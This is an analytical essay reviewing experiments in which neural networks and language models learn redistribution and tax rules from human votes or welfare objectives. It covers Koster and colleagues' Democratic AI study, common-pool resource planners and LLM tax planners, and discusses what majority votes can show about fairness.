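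Koster and colleagues first observed how 756 people responded to the three rival rules when the endowment of the other three players was 2, 4 or 10. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players quickly learned to contribute more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower in groups where the others were poorer. The strict egalitarian figures came from a practice game that everybody played first, so inexperience may have affected them. However, the researchers found nearly the same pattern in their next experiment, which varied the order of the rules.

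### Training a rule to win votes

Testing thousands of possible rules on people would have cost too much, so Koster and colleagues built virtual players. These were neural networks, trained on games played by about 4,000 people, that predicted a player's next contribution from the endowments, contributions and payouts so far.

The virtual players also had to vote. In early tests, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by their endowment. The researchers therefore made each virtual player more likely to vote for whichever of two rules gave it the larger total for this ratio.

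A second neural network designed the rule. In each round it received the four players' endowments, their contributions, and the fraction of their endowment each had contributed, and it set each player's share of the fund. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step to increase a numerical reward, in this case the expected number of votes the rule would win against a rival. They repeated the adjustment 10,000 times, simulating 2,048 votes each time. They then tested the result on people, added the new games to their data and trained again.

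This objective includes no measure of fairness, but it favours poor players. One coin is half the endowment of a player with 2 coins and a tenth of the endowment of a player with 10. If both are equally undecided, moving a coin from the rich player's payout to the poor player's therefore gains five times as much support as it loses. The main limit on such transfers is that a rich player who gets too little back will stop contributing, which leaves less to divide. These two effects could explain much of the rule that training produced, even if people's views about justice played no part.

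The researchers chose the rival through a simulated tournament among a family of rules with two settings. The first sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution versus the average contribution of the others. The second sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of endowments. The supplement to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives results for nine of these rules, and the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others.

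The bargaining rule cᵢ + 0.15C also belongs to this family. It counts contributions in coins and gives a player's own contribution a weight of about 0.72. The nine rules did not include it, but they did include the libertarian rule, which has a weight of 1, and a rule with a weight of one half. These two got 47 and 42 percent of the virtual votes, respectively, against the liberal egalitarian rule. A rule between them would probably have lost too, at least among voters who care about payouts relative to endowments.

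### The learned rule

The learned rule mostly pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. A rich player who contributed 4 coins out of 10 would get 1.9 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule and close to zero under the learned one. If the rich player got nothing, each poor player who had contributed everything could get 5.3 coins.

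Koster and colleagues describe the learned rule as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum. A libertarian would reject its compensation for unequal starting wealth, and a strict egalitarian would object to its penalty for people who hold back. A liberal egalitarian could accept the compensation but might question the penalty. If people are responsible for their choices, someone who contributes 40 percent should get less than someone who contributes 50 percent, but it isn't obvious why the difference should be so large. The penalty is easier to defend as an incentive than as what the player deserves.

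Using fractions also assumes that giving 2 coins out of 2 is as great a contribution as giving 10 out of 10. This is plausible if the aim is to ignore luck in the draw. But the rule also treats a rich player who gives 8 of 10 coins as contributing less than a poor player who gives 2 of 2, even though the rich player is left with only as much as the poor player started with.

The network had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not punish someone for past behaviour. Koster and colleagues imposed this restriction partly to keep the rule simple enough to describe. They could plot the rule as a surface showing the rich player's share for each combination of contributions.

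### Elections against other rules

New players tried the learned rule and one rival for ten rounds each, in varying order, and then voted. They then played four more rounds for money, and the chance that a group played these under a given rule equalled that rule's share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. Players learned how the rules worked by playing under them rather than from an explanation.

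The preprint breaks the votes down by endowment. The last column covers a "rational" rule, which the researchers trained the same way but with simulated players who adjusted their contributions to increase their own earnings instead of imitating people.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
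| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| All groups | 66% | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| Number of voters | 776 | 740 | 1,768 | 736 |

The counts in the two versions of the paper differ slightly. The text reports 951 votes out of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 54.5 percent, but the breakdown has 1,768 voters, which would make the share 53.8 percent. The text also gives 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons together, which matches the breakdown only if the strict egalitarian comparison is left out.

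The learned rule did worst when endowments were most unequal, at 10, 2, 2 and 2, winning only 162 of 372 votes against the older liberal egalitarian rule. It had won 51 percent of the virtual players' votes with the same endowments. Koster and colleagues combined this group with the 10, 4, 4, 4 group and found no reliable difference between the two rules, but their one-sided test could detect only a preference for the learned rule, not a preference against it. There is therefore no evidence that people preferred the learned rule at the highest level of inequality, and some sign that they preferred the liberal egalitarian one.

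The "rational" rule paid nearly everything to the poor players when endowments were unequal. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less than it did under the learned rule.

In a final experiment, human referees competed with the learned rule for votes. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4. Among 244 new players, 62 percent voted for the learned rule. The human referees were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poor players less for contributing most of what they had. The comparison somewhat favours the network, since the referees practised on only a few games and the network trained on millions.

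### What a majority vote can show

People may have voted for the learned rule because most of them started poor, because it kept contributions up, or because they thought it was just. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

The learned rule still won in the groups where everyone received 10 coins and there was no poor majority. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical in these groups, because every contribution is divided by the same endowment. The learned rule got 319 of the 504 votes against them, or 63 percent. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues explain in their later review, *Deep mechanism design* (2025), that the learned rule paid generous contributors more than their proportional share, and suggest that this helped people find out sooner that contributing was worthwhile. The "rational" rule was just as popular in these groups, so a system could win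 their votes without data on how people actually behave.

The poor players did not vote as a bloc either. They cast three quarters of the votes in every unequal group, so the learned rule would have won at least 75 percent if they had all supported it, but its share was always lower.

Generosity to the poor did not guarantee victory for the "rational" rule, which gave poor players a large share of a shrinking fund. If they had voted only on their share, the rule should have done best where inequality was greatest. In the two most unequal conditions, the learned rule won 53 percent of 292 votes, a lead that could be due to chance. The evidence that voters reward a rule for keeping the rich player involved is therefore strongest where the endowments differed less.

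Koster and colleagues also examined which differences between two rules predicted a person's vote. The voter's payout relative to their endowment predicted it in all four comparisons, and their payout in coins predicted it in two. The group's total contributions added no predictive power in any of them. Since a larger fund raises individual payouts, this suggests that people valued contributions mainly for the payouts they produced.

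After voting, the players answered questions about the referees, including which would be fairer, which would make everyone better off, and which would make them individually better off. People who called a referee fairer were more likely to have voted for it. But the answer about being individually better off was by far the strongest predictor of their vote, and the researchers conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The answers about fairness are hard to interpret because people gave them after the vote, when they may have wanted to justify their choice, as Konow's self-interested dividers seem to have done.

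The strict egalitarian rule may have had an additional disadvantage. The screen showed earnings before and after the referee's intervention, starting from equal shares, so a strict egalitarian referee appeared to do nothing. Koster and colleagues ran extra tests in which players also practised under the libertarian rule. The learned rule still won, but the strict egalitarian referee would have looked just as inactive in these tests.

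A deeper problem with treating votes as evidence of justice is that the result depends on how many players are rich. Suppose everyone contributes everything and votes for whichever rule pays them more. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, equal shares give each player 6.4 and the libertarian rule gives each poor player 3.2, so equal shares win by three votes to one. With endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the fund grows to 51.2 and equal shares give each player 12.8. The libertarian rule gives each rich player 16 and the poor player 3.2, so it wins by three votes to one. A random draw sets the endowments in both cases, so the moral case for compensating the unlucky is the same.

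Koster and colleagues warn that a democratic objective can favour the many at the expense of the few, a problem often called the tyranny of the majority. They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in most societies. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. Such protections would have to be based on something other than the vote, such as an account of need. The researchers also say they are proposing a research method and do not support government by AI.

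Critics also object to the name. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra et al., 2022) calls the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". Tacchetti and colleagues partly agree, saying that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives. They add that researchers still decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them.

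Votes would be better evidence of fairness if the voters had no stake. Researchers could pay outsiders a fixed fee to watch a group play under two rules and choose between them. Or players could try both rules, then vote before endowments were drawn again. This would bring them closer to Rawls's original position, although a cautious player and a fair-minded one might still vote alike. Researchers would learn little about need or earned wealth from either design unless they also varied why one player had more coins than another.

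### Keeping a common pool alive

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a follow-up project, HCMD-zero, which kept votes as the objective but did not use a hand-picked rival. It started with a random rule, collected votes between two versions of it, trained a better rule on simulated voters, and repeated the process with new people. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

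Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, rewarded a planner for the players' total earnings instead of votes, regardless of how those earnings were divided. A journal version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, appeared in 2025. In their game, the planner hands out units from a common pool of 200 to four players. Each player keeps some units as earnings and returns the rest, which grow by 40 percent when they go back into the pool. The pool can never hold more than 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty.

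The researchers compared the learned planner with an equal-split rule, a rule proportional to what each player had just returned, and an even mixture of the two. They tested each planner on 40 groups of four people for up to 40 rounds.

| Planner | Games that lasted to the end with all four players active |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Even mixture | 30% |
| Proportional | 0% |
| Learned | 55% |

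When the pool was shared equally, players could keep everything they received and rely on others to refill it, and the pool usually collapsed. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. The pool survived in 60 percent of those games, but never with every player still taking part. Total earnings were about 150 percent higher under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, and players' earnings were more equal.

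The learned planner's objective gave no weight to equality, so the more equal earnings were a by-product of keeping people in the game. The planner excluded players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. Someone who values equality for its own sake might welcome this outcome, but the same objective might not produce it in a game where excluding people raises the total.

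The researchers then wrote a simple formula that imitates this behaviour. If the pool holds R units, equal shares get a weight of (R/200)²² and the proportional rule gets the rest. The weight on equal shares is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and almost zero at 150. In one experiment, the formula did about as well as the learned planner. In another, it produced lower total earnings than a retrained planner but a more equal distribution.

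Players preferred the simple formula and judged it fairer than the retrained planner, although they earned less in total under it. This is a counterexample to the idea that people call fair whatever makes the group richest. But the researchers had explained the formula to the players, who may have liked it partly because they could understand it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks in which each person shares several overlapping local pools with neighbours. Its planner is designed to promote cooperation and make the resources last, again without controlling what anyone does.

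### Tax rules and their objectives

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, which other researchers trained to tax simulated workers and return the money in equal payments. Its objective was to maximize the product of total pre-tax income and a measure of income equality. This formula resembles Nash's, but it multiplies two properties of the whole society instead of each person's gain over a disagreement point, so it doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. The AI Economist's tax rates were above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent on low incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such rates.

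More recent projects use a language model as the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports greater equality without much loss of productivity, the two aims its planner had to balance. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, both as the planner and as 100 workers with invented biographies and realistic American earning power. The workers chose their hours, the planner proposed tax rates, and everyone received an equal share of the revenue. After each change, the planner received feedback on the results and proposed new rates.

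Karten and colleagues told the planner to maximise the sum of uᵢ/zᵢ, where uᵢ is a worker's utility and zᵢ is that worker's pre-tax income. A unit of utility therefore counts ten times as much for a worker who earns $20,000 as for one who earns $200,000. In one set of simulations, the planner's rates scored 93 percent higher on this measure than the American federal rates, and the best rates from a direct search scored 114 percent higher. These results show that the model can pursue a stated objective, but not that its taxes are fairer, because Congress did not design the federal rates to maximise this sum.

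The weights also favour low earners regardless of whether luck or choice explains their earnings, a distinction that matters to liberal egalitarians. Income in the simulation equals skill times hours worked, so a worker with low skill and long hours can have the same income as one with high skill and short hours. The formula then gives their utilities the same weight.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a planner every year. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility at about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each new tax schedule. All the voters were copies of one small model, so the results are weak evidence about real elections. But the three-worker case illustrates the danger that Koster and colleagues described, since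 the two workers needed only each other's votes to keep the third worse off.
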